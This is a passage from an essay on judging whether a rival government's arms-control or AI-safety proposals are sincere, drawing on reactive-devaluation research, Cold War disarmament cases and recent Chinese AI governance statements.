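The example divides states into sincere and insincere ones, but a state seeking an advantage may still be sincere.

American arms control in the 1980s combined real fear with a search for advantage. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations talked of "strategic stability", which had traditionally meant that neither side would gain by striking first, but adapted the idea to shift the nuclear balance in America's favor. They sought to limit the Soviet lead in numbers while leaving America's advanced technology unconstrained. Yet Reagan also had a "strongly expressed belief in a nuclear-free world", in the words of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. A Soviet analyst who inferred from the American negotiators' aims that Reagan's horror of nuclear weapons was an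 act would probably have been wrong.

The same arithmetic shows that seeking an advantage is weak evidence of insincerity. Imagine 100 possible Chinese governments, of which 40 are sincere, and suppose that 30 of those 40 also want an advantage over the United States, as do all 60 of the insincere ones. A Chinese diplomat then uses a meeting on AI safety to complain about chip controls, as McGuire says Chinese diplomats did in 2024, and the observer takes this as proof that the government wants an advantage. That rules out only the 10 sincere governments that don't want one. Of the remaining 90, 30 are sincere, so the probability of sincerity falls from 40% to 33%. The complaint would be much stronger evidence of insincerity if sincere governments rarely sought advantages, but they usually do.

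Stronger evidence would come from a case where safety and advantage conflicted. If a government accepted a limit that hurt its own companies more than its rival's, a desire for advantage could not easily explain the choice.

### How people react to an adversary's proposal

Bayes' rule describes how observers should weigh evidence, but real observers often react first to who is speaking. One example is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

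The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues tested this with a real Soviet proposal, the plan to abolish nuclear weapons that Mikhail Gorbachev announced on 15 January 1986. Its first stage would have cut strategic nuclear weapons by half over five to eight years, according to the National Security Archive. The researchers described drastic nuclear cuts of this kind to pedestrians in California and varied only the stated author. When they credited the plan to Reagan, 90% of respondents said it would favor the United States or treat both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they credited it to Gorbachev. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) discusses this research.

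Compared with the group that heard about the analysts, Reagan's name added 10 percentage points and Gorbachev's took away 36. Most of the difference therefore came from distrust of Gorbachev rather than loyalty to Reagan.

Some of that distrust may have been reasonable. Few pedestrians can judge the military effects of an arms treaty, but they can guess that a Soviet leader would not knowingly offer one that hurt the Soviet Union, so the leader's name was evidence about the plan's contents. The survey measured how much people discounted the plan but didn't show how much discounting was justified. It also recorded the quick reactions of pedestrians who had no staff to study the terms and no responsibility for the outcome.

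Ross's group found a similar pattern at Stanford University, where students were demanding that the university sell its investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. Students tended to think less of a compromise plan once they heard the university was about to adopt it. An offer may lose some appeal just because the other side is willing to make it. If so, American officials could ask China for a safety commitment and then value it less when Beijing agreed.

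*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies that used peace plans from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews read a plan that Israel's own government had written. They rated it lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians, and many of them were in effect rejecting their own government's position. The second study used a Palestinian plan, and both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated it lower when they thought the other side had written it.

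The second study also found the bias between political camps within the same country. Arabs and hawkish Jews, but not dovish Jews, thought that a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. The hawks discounted their own country's proposal because they distrusted the politicians behind it. Something similar may happen when Americans who dislike AI companies or safety advocates hear a proposal from Amodei.

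In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who wrote it. The ambiguous word *anquan* could produce this effect in AI diplomacy. A reader who trusts China may think a sentence about AI *anquan* refers to accidents, while one who doesn't may think it refers to censorship.

The effect also extends to people outside the conflict. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on an experiment in which pro-Israeli Americans thought a hypothetical plan favored the Palestinians when they believed Palestinians had written it. A rival's reaction can also change how people see an offer. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, another Israeli experiment, found that Israeli Jews rated their own side's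 concession differently depending on whether a news report said the opponent had accepted or rejected it.

Governments normally make foreign policy in groups, so *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups reduce hawkish biases. It reports three large experiments, one of them on reactive devaluation with China as the adversary. Some participants decided alone, some discussed the problem as equals in online chatrooms, and some advised a leader who made the final choice. Neither kind of group reduced the biases significantly. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". However, the participants were not officials, and an hour in a chatroom is weak evidence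 of how a government department with experts who have worked on China for twenty years would decide.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran these experiments with simulated participants, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o profiles drawn from real respondents' survey answers. The simulations matched the human results in all three individual experiments and pointed in the same direction in five of six group comparisons. This adds little to the evidence about people, because the model's training data probably included descriptions of such well-known biases. A 2024 experiment with human groups by Wayne and others, which Zhu and colleagues cite, is more useful. Groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and they changed their minds less in response to new information. A committee that behaved this way would need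 a stronger costly signal to change its mind than any of its members would need alone.

Researchers have done less work on Chinese proposals about AI. In the closest experiment, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary international agreements on AI. The researchers randomly varied the number of countries taking part, the means of enforcement, the subject, and who led the drafting (China, the United States, the European Union, the United Nations, or India and Brazil together). People across the six countries preferred the United Nations to lead and favored broad participation and some form of enforcement.

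This fits other survey results, in which both Americans and Chinese trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. But people may prefer the United Nations because they think it is fairer or that more countries would join, so the preference does not necessarily mean they would think less of the same text if China had written it. To test whether they would, researchers could show Americans a paragraph on loss of control from a Chinese statement and credit it at random to Beijing, Washington or a panel of scientists, as Ross and Stillinger did with the arms plan.

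### How officials judged Soviet intentions

Survey respondents have no intelligence reports and nothing at stake, so political scientists have used speeches and archives to study how decision-makers judged a rival.

In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti coded what John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state in 1953, had said about the Soviet Union in speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He recorded how hostile, strong, successful and good or bad Dulles considered the country. When Dulles saw Soviet behavior as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but his opinion of its basic character hardly changed.

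Dulles therefore had an explanation ready for any concession. When Moscow announced large cuts to its army in the mid-1950s, he attributed them to economic strain. He also suggested that he would rather the soldiers stood guard than built atomic bombs. Because he read friendly acts as signs of strain, only hostile acts counted for him as evidence of Soviet intentions. He thought an untrustworthy Soviet Union would make concessions about as readily as a trustworthy one. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so no concession could have changed his mind.

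Jervis proposed in a 1968 article on misperception that a person's existing theory influences their interpretation of evidence more when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. Statements about AI safety are unusually ambiguous because they concern a catastrophe that hasn't happened and use terms that are hard to translate precisely. McGuire's proposal for "maximum pressure" on China would add another ambiguity, the kind Dulles exploited. If Beijing accepted limits on AI after falling 18 months behind, Americans could attribute this to the pressure without concluding anything about whether Chinese leaders were afraid.

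Holsti could not show that Dulles was wrong. The Soviet economy was under strain, and a concession made out of weakness may look like one made out of goodwill. Holsti also relied on public statements, and a secretary of state who wanted allies to keep spending on defense had reason to sound unimpressed, whatever he thought in private.

Keren Yarhi-Milo used declassified records to get closer to what officials told each other. Her cases include how the Carter administration and Reagan's second administration judged Soviet intentions. She tested her selective attention thesis, which holds that personal biases and organizational habits determine which evidence people find credible. She concluded that political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, including impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes overlooked costly signals. Intelligence agencies relied more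 on what they had spent years learning to count, mainly the adversary's weapons.

Talks with Gorbachev did a lot to change Reagan's view of Soviet intentions, while American intelligence analysts continued to give great weight to Soviet military power. A leader can learn things in person that satellites cannot detect, but a skilled deceiver can exploit such a meeting. Although weapons are hard to fake, a state may keep them because it is frightened rather than because it plans to attack.

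Similar habits could divide Washington over AI. A president who has just met Xi may judge China's intentions by Xi's tone, while analysts count chips, data centers and the months between model releases. The archives Yarhi-Milo used can show which evidence officials cited to each other, but officials sometimes cite evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Historians also need records from Moscow to find out who judged Soviet intentions correctly, and the equivalent records in Beijing are closed.

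## Cold War proposals that were dismissed as propaganda

Some of Moscow's secret records have opened since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Washington has declassified many of its own. Historians can now compare what officials said in public about a disarmament proposal with what they wrote to each other at the time. Suspicious officials were right about some proposals and wrong about others, and they distrusted American offers as well as Soviet ones. These historians were not writing about AI, so any lesson for judging China is an extrapolation.

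### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply, 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. It would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. Baruch took most of this from an earlier plan by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, that plan deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

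The Soviet government had obvious reasons to be suspicious. The plan would have required it to stop its own bomb work and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and to give up its veto in an organization where the United States could usually count on a majority. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly on 29 October that the plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly.

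Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had already made a counterproposal on 19 June. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would ban atomic weapons and "provide for destruction of existing stores". All the existing stores were American. Like the Stockholm Appeal four years later, the proposal put the ban first and left inspection vague.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's papers that show how the Soviet position then changed. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, complained to Molotov that it was conducting a "passive defense" and looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control with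 special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that inspectors of atomic energy be separate from inspectors of other arms.

Ten members of the UN commission voted to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from going further.

Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Wilson Center account concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan served that goal whether or not he thought agreement possible. Americans who considered the counterproposal propaganda were therefore largely right. Molotov added inspection to the proposal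 because he was losing an argument without it, and he could do so without slowing the bomb program. If Beijing added a phrase about international oversight to one of its AI proposals, the phrase would deserve little weight until Chinese officials said who could inspect what.

The sincerity of Baruch's own offer is harder to judge. Stalin would probably have refused any plan that stopped his bomb, so his refusal is no evidence about whether the Americans would have given up theirs. The plan would eventually have ended the American monopoly, a large concession, but it required the weaker country to take the first risk. The Americans may have been sincere and still offered terms that a frightened rival could not accept.

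### The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons and were negotiating privately with Britain, France and Canada in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. For years the Soviet Union had demanded a ban on nuclear weapons regardless of any agreement on armies or inspection. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths 1965), a study for the US government, dates the change to September 1954, when the Soviet delegate agreed to negotiate on the basis of a British and French plan. Moscow returned to its old demand in February 1955 and dropped it again in March.

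On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted much of what the Western governments had been asking for:

- It had wanted every great power to cut its forces by a third, which would have left the Soviet army as far ahead as before. It now accepted Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France.
- It accepted the Western timing for abolishing nuclear weapons.
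- It accepted a single control organization instead of two successive ones.
- It proposed a ban on nuclear tests, which no great power had done before, and observation posts at ports, railway junctions, highways and airfields to warn of a surprise attack.

The French delegate, Jules Moch, said that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". His American colleague, James Wadsworth, was "gratified" that Moscow had largely accepted American ideas.

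Western governments had good reasons for caution. They wanted inspectors to go wherever they thought necessary, while the Soviet plan confined inspectors to an agreed list of sites. Soviet officials also conceded that a country could hide bombs from any inspectors, yet still called for complete nuclear disarmament. "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control," said Premier Nikolai Bulganin. The plan would have closed all overseas bases within two years, which would have hurt the United States far more than the Soviet Union. It would also have left the punishment of violators to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Bulganin dropped the demand about bases in July but added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller countries, at a time when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000.

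The British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, gave the Western case in Parliament that November. He said the proposals embodied suggestions "long urged by the Western Powers" but that Moscow had not accepted adequate control (Hansard 1955).

American conduct was also open to question. On 18 May the Western majority adjourned the subcommittee over Soviet protests, to wait for a summit in Geneva. At the summit, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air, and the Western leaders did not return to the positions they had debated in the spring. On 6 September, four months after the Soviet Union accepted many of the American terms, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every American position that predated the summit, so the United States no longer stood by those terms.

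In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concluded from declassified American records that Washington did not want a disarmament agreement in 1955. Its behavior looks like reactive devaluation, as though it liked its own terms less once Moscow had agreed to them, but Evangelista's explanation is simpler. He uses two models from game theory and classifies 1955 as a case of the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would rather disarm together than arm together, but each is tempted to cheat and afraid of being cheated. In Deadlock, at least one side would rather have both arm. Reassurance and inspection can help in a Prisoner's Dilemma but are useless in Deadlock. Evangelista stresses coalitions within governments and questions explanations based on the mental habits of individual leaders.

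The evidence took decades to emerge. In June 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Eisenhower a memorandum on Stassen's disarmament proposals. Reagan administration officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989.

The Soviet offer may still have been insincere. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have timed it to influence the summit, since the West issued its invitation on the same day. But Western negotiators could have tested the offer by pressing Moscow on inspection, and they gave up that chance. If Beijing accepted an American demand about AI and Washington then withdrew the demand, Washington still wouldn't know whether Beijing was sincere, and Chinese officials would have a reason to doubt American sincerity.

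Khrushchev went much further on 18 September 1959, when he proposed to the UN General Assembly that all countries disarm completely within four years. He also pointed to the 1955 proposals as a plan for more limited steps.

### Whether Soviet leaders feared nuclear war

Soviet leaders used the fear of nuclear war as propaganda, but they also felt it. On 12 March 1954, less than two weeks after a huge American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Premier Georgy Malenkov said in an election speech that a new world war would mean the end of civilization. His colleagues objected, and in April he retreated to the official line that such a war would destroy capitalism. They still held the speech against him when they removed him as premier the next winter. At a closed meeting in January, recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning*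 (1955), Molotov called the warning "a very dangerous theoretical error". Khrushchev complained in February that it would "demobilize people", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *[Uncorrected] Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955). Yet within a year or so Khrushchev himself abandoned the doctrine that another world war was inevitable. In an interview published in Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a Soviet general recalled a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Brezhnev "trembled" when the officers asked him to push a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. A Defense Ministry study had found in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Documents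 from the National Security Archive (2018) show that in September 1984 Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, wrote in a secret letter that the agency's "most important" activity was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike".

The interviewed officers were recalling events from long before and had reason to present their old plans as defensive. Chebrikov's letter is better evidence because he wrote it at the time and did not expect foreigners to read it. Party doctrine promised victory, so Soviet leaders had reason to sound less afraid in public than they were, as Malenkov's fate shows. An official who contradicts party doctrine by expressing alarm therefore gives stronger evidence of fear than a diplomat who repeats an approved warning.

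According to Burr and Savranskaya, nearly all the interviewees thought the United States was preparing to strike first, and Soviet planners responded by seeking more missiles rather than disarming. If Chinese leaders fear AI in the same way, they may build it faster.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Western governments should have been more suspicious of Moscow's promise to give up biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, and on 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Western officials accepted this partly because they thought the weapons had little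 military value.

The Soviet government then expanded its program. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, described it in testimony published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The ministries of defense, agriculture and health each ran major facilities, as did Biopreparat, a new organization that was civilian in name only. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a large military testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea.

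Leitenberg interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists, and concluded that American disinformation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. American counterintelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a continuing American program, a "patently counterproductive" effort that could have let Soviet leaders excuse the violation by saying they thought the Americans were cheating too.

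Outsiders had one early clue in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials correctly suspected an accident at a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists considered that explanation plausible for years.

In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. American and British diplomats protested in Moscow on 15 May 1990, and the program's officials drafted a denial. Kanatjan Alibekov, a Biopreparat scientist later known as Ken Alibek, took the draft to Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov. "I know that none of what is written here is true," Karpov told him, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. The History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*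 reports that Kremlin documents confirm the decision to keep concealing the program after Pasechnik defected. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992.

The Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention was little evidence of good faith, because the treaty had no inspection regime. An AI agreement without inspections would have the same problem, and a secret training run might be even harder to detect than an anthrax laboratory.

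The dates also make it hard to judge a whole government as sincere or insincere. The 1990 cover-up took place under Mikhail Gorbachev, who by then had opened Soviet missile bases to American inspectors. A state can keep its promises about one technology while lying about another, so Chinese good faith on nuclear weapons would be limited evidence of good faith on AI.

### Reagan's zero option, 1981

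In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe to counter new Soviet missiles aimed at the region. Large protests followed. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range missiles, which became known as the "zero option". The Soviet missiles were already in place and carried about 1,100 warheads, while the first American ones would not arrive for two years.

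Few people expected Moscow to agree. An American diplomat interviewed for ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) credited the idea to Richard Perle and the Pentagon, and remembered that people saw it as "impossible and ridiculous" and as an attempt to sabotage the negotiations.

Some members of the administration later said much the same. Historian Lawrence Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes one who said the purpose was to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed" so that the deployment would go ahead. Other officials denied this, but they were open about the plan's value as propaganda. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, said the government needed a "plausible basis" for advocating its missiles, and that the most plausible one was a willingness to give them up. The History News Network article that quotes him adds that Reagan's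 speech was timed to reach the largest European audience.

Soviet officials rejected Reagan's zero option as a ploy and walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and gradually accepted the idea. In 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan restrict the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his missile defense program, before they could reach a deal. According to the State Department history *Milestones*, the Reagan administration was more inclined to consider the Soviet offer because it had proposed the zero option itself.

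Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. The National Security Archive (2019) credits the negotiators with breaking new ground in verification and notes that the Soviet side made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspection. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

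Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* says Moscow changed its mind because "the Soviets folded" once the American missiles were in Europe. The deployment did give Moscow something to bargain for, but Soviet leaders held out for more than three years afterward, and the agreement came only under a new leader who wanted cuts for his own reasons. The article also says that experts who dismissed the offer as propaganda "were wrong". They did mispredict the outcome, but some of Reagan's officials shared their view of the motive behind it.

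A government can therefore get a real agreement by accepting an offer that the other side expects it to refuse. American officials who think a Chinese AI proposal is empty could accept it on the condition that both sides admit inspectors. Beijing would then have to agree or explain publicly why it would not.

### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the pause three times, the last time until 1 January 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported that a State Department spokesman responded to the last extension by saying a moratorium was "not in our security interests".

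American officials wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons to ensure that existing ones were reliable and to develop new ones. They also remembered that in 1961 the Soviet Union had ended an earlier pause with a large series of explosions. They had long doubted that they could detect small underground tests. The partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests because Moscow had refused to allow up to five inspections a year of suspicious tremors on its territory.

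Gorbachev's government went some way toward meeting that last objection. In October 1985 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In May 1986 Velikhov signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, and by July American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometers from the site. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall in *An appreciation* that there was "strong opposition" in the Politburo to opening the area before the Americans had admitted a Soviet team.

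In 1987 Velikhov and the American group organized a visit to a radar under construction in Siberia, at a site where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. The Reagan administration had already called the radar a violation. The Soviet government began to tear it down in 1990.

In a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, senior Soviet officials wrote that their moratorium on nuclear testing had been of "great importance in political terms" even though the United States had refused to join (*Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986). They counted 23 American tests during the pause and warned that further abstention "might cause harm to our security". They recommended resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, to "exert further pressure on the US". They also chose days for the announcement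 to suit the Western press, which carried its fullest analysis at the end of the week.

The officials believed that the pause brought political gains and also put Soviet security at some risk. A skeptic could quote their memorandum as proof of a propaganda campaign, but they were writing in secret and had no need to pretend to each other that the pause was risky. They advised their government to return to the moratorium at any time if the Americans stopped too.

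The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. A Soviet officer said the Americans had carried out 26 tests by then, four of them unannounced (Los Angeles Times, *A-Test Not Part of Series*, 1987). The moratorium had failed to stop American tests, but it had more effect in Congress. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union maintained its own moratorium. That measure didn't become law, but in 1992 Congress set a deadline for ending American tests, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Von Hippel and colleagues give the seismologists much of the credit for reviving the idea of a test ban, but they helped to organize the seismologists' project, and the end of the Cold War must also have made a ban easier to accept.

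The Soviet decision to let American scientists install instruments near Semipalatinsk is the best example here of a credible signal, because a government that planned to test nuclear weapons in secret would have been much less willing to allow it. China could do something similar by letting foreign researchers test its most capable AI models before release or examine the computing records of a large data center. Such access would be better evidence of sincerity than another speech, even if Chinese officials timed the announcement for maximum publicity.

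### Gorbachev's abolition plan, 1986

Gorbachev sent Reagan a letter on 14 January 1986 and published his plan to abolish nuclear weapons the next day, without waiting for an answer. The first stage would halve strategic weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would give up tactical weapons and stop testing. The last weapons would be gone by the end of 1999. Gorbachev also wanted a ban on weapons in space, which would have blocked SDI.

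Most of Reagan's senior advisers were suspicious of Gorbachev's plan. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Reagan it was "largely propaganda" meant to stop SDI by exploiting Reagan's hope of abolishing nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed any new American step. A more careful intelligence analysis found "considerable propaganda" but described Gorbachev's ultimate objectives as unclear. America's allies worried about abolition itself. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, thought it would remove the American nuclear protection that Western Europe relied on against larger Soviet armies.

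The National Security Archive has compared these papers with the recollections of Soviet officials. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had started work on the plan in spring 1985. By these accounts, he and the other drafters thought there was almost no chance the Americans would accept it, and they valued it as propaganda and as a strong negotiating position. The Archive likens their thinking to that of the Americans who drafted the zero option. Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could exploit its advantage in conventional forces.

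According to his spokesman and biographer, Andrey Grachev, Gorbachev instead hoped to restart talks that had stalled since he met Reagan in Geneva, and thought a bold plan would appeal to a president who hated nuclear weapons. By adopting his generals' proposal, he also "trapped" them into supporting deep cuts. Grachev was close to Gorbachev and had reason to present him favorably, but his account of the drafters draws on one of the Soviet generals involved in arms control.

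Adelman was therefore roughly right about the people who drafted the plan and wrong about the leader who adopted it. A Chinese AI initiative may also involve a foreign ministry that wants influence, a technology ministry that wants chips, and scientists who fear an accident. Asking whether "China" is sincere can hide such disagreements.

Reagan reacted differently from his advisers. Paul Nitze, one of his arms control negotiators, recalled Reagan asking why they should wait until 2000. On 3 February the president wrote in his diary that some officials wanted to call the plan a publicity stunt and that he had refused. He preferred to accept the overall goal and work on the details. If the plan was a stunt, he wrote, this would be "revealed by them". His formal reply on 22 February addressed only part of the first stage, chiefly the medium-range missiles.

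Gorbachev read the limited reply as a dismissal. He told visiting members of Congress in April that if his proposals were propaganda, the Americans should "catch Gorbachev at his word" and accept them. He didn't know that Reagan had privately reasoned in almost the same way. Each leader was ready to test the other, but the American government's cautious answer hid the president's interest. Chinese and American officials could make a similar mistake about AI if they mistook an agency's guarded statement for their rival's full position.

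At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to laboratories and Reagan refused. Gorbachev's plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999 fell far short of its goal, but the exchange helped produce the INF Treaty, a result that neither the plan's drafters nor its American critics had expected.

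### What the cases can and cannot support

These cases are a selected sample. People remember them because something surprising happened, archives opened, or a scientist defected. Historians have paid much less attention to the many routine proposals that diplomats read out at the United Nations and then forgot. The share of famous proposals that were sincere therefore can't be used as the probability that the next Chinese one is sincere. An observer who starts from 40%, as in the worked example, has to justify that figure in some other way. The cases are also not independent, since Gorbachev took part in the last three.

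Soviet officials offered weak inspection or none in 1946, 1955 and 1972, but accepted much more from 1986. Records show that they made their 1946 counterproposal for political advantage, that nobody tested their 1955 offer, and that the Soviet Union massively violated the 1972 agreement. The later acceptance of inspection led to a treaty with working inspections. This suggests that willingness to admit inspectors is a useful sign of sincerity, but the sample is small, and Gorbachev's other policies may explain the difference.

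| Proposal | Motive, as far as records show | Cost to the proposer | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control on terms that protected the United States during the transition | Its monopoly, but only at the end | International ownership and inspection | Blocked by the Soviet Union |
| Soviet counterproposal, 1946 | Denying the United States political gains from its monopoly | None while bomb work continued | Vague; inspection added after criticism | No agreement |
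| Soviet proposals, May 1955 | Uncertain | Large army cuts if the West accepted | Fixed posts and limited access | The United States reserved its positions |
| Soviet signature of the Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Uncertain, but leaders did not intend to comply | Almost none | None | Secret violation for about 20 years |
| Zero option, 1981 | Disputed; partly to win over European opinion | 572 planned missiles | Extensive in the final treaty | INF Treaty, 1987 |
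| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Pressure on the United States and a halt to testing | About 18 months without tests; some secrecy | American seismologists near the test site | American tests continued; support for a ban revived |
| Abolition plan, 1986 | Propaganda for its drafters; a way to restart talks for Gorbachev | Little unless the United States accepted | Intrusive inspection accepted in later talks | No abolition, but progress toward the INF Treaty |

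## What China has said and signed on AI safety

Historians can now read the internal papers behind several Soviet proposals, but nobody outside the Chinese government can yet read those behind its AI proposals. The public texts do show what Beijing wants other countries to do. In four major texts from 2023 to 2026, Chinese officials called for human control of AI, objected to American technology restrictions and asked for a larger role for developing countries in making the rules, but never asked the United States or anyone else to slow down.

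Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, addressed the Security Council on 18 July 2023. That October, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on Belt and Road, China's program of infrastructure investment abroad. The World AI Conference in Shanghai produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, and Xi opened the same conference a year later.

| Text | Restraint on AI development | Access to technology | Who makes the rules |
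|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's statement, July 2023 | Companies should avoid risky technologies; humans must be able to stop AI | No "exclusive small clubs" or technological barriers | Each country at home, with the UN coordinating |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Human control, testing by level of risk, prudence in military AI | Equal rights to develop AI, open source, no "unilateral coercive measures" | Talks on a UN institution; more say for developing countries |
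| Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk assessment and emergency response, but no limits | More data centers, shared data, open source, fewer technology barriers | UN bodies and international standards organizations |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Monitoring, early warning, measures against loss of control | Open source, training for developing countries, no "overstretching" of national security | A framework based on consensus, "at an early date" |

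### Restraint

The Security Council statement comes closest to a request for restraint. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) warned that AI could turn into a "runaway wild horse" and said humans must be able to press a stop button. Zeng Yi, who later joined Sanders's panel, went further at the same meeting and said AI could cause human extinction. Zhang also wanted leading technology companies to "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Most of the leading companies were American, so a suspicious reader could see this as an attempt to hold them back. However, Zhang did not define risky technologies or propose a way to stop companies from building them.

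Chinese officials left that request out of the three later texts. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the only call for prudence in developing AI concerns military uses, and it applies to "all countries, especially major countries", which would include China. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) devotes one of its 13 points to safety. Most of the others urge countries to do more with AI, and often to do it faster. The plan recommends "bold experimentation", wider use in industry and quicker construction of data centers.

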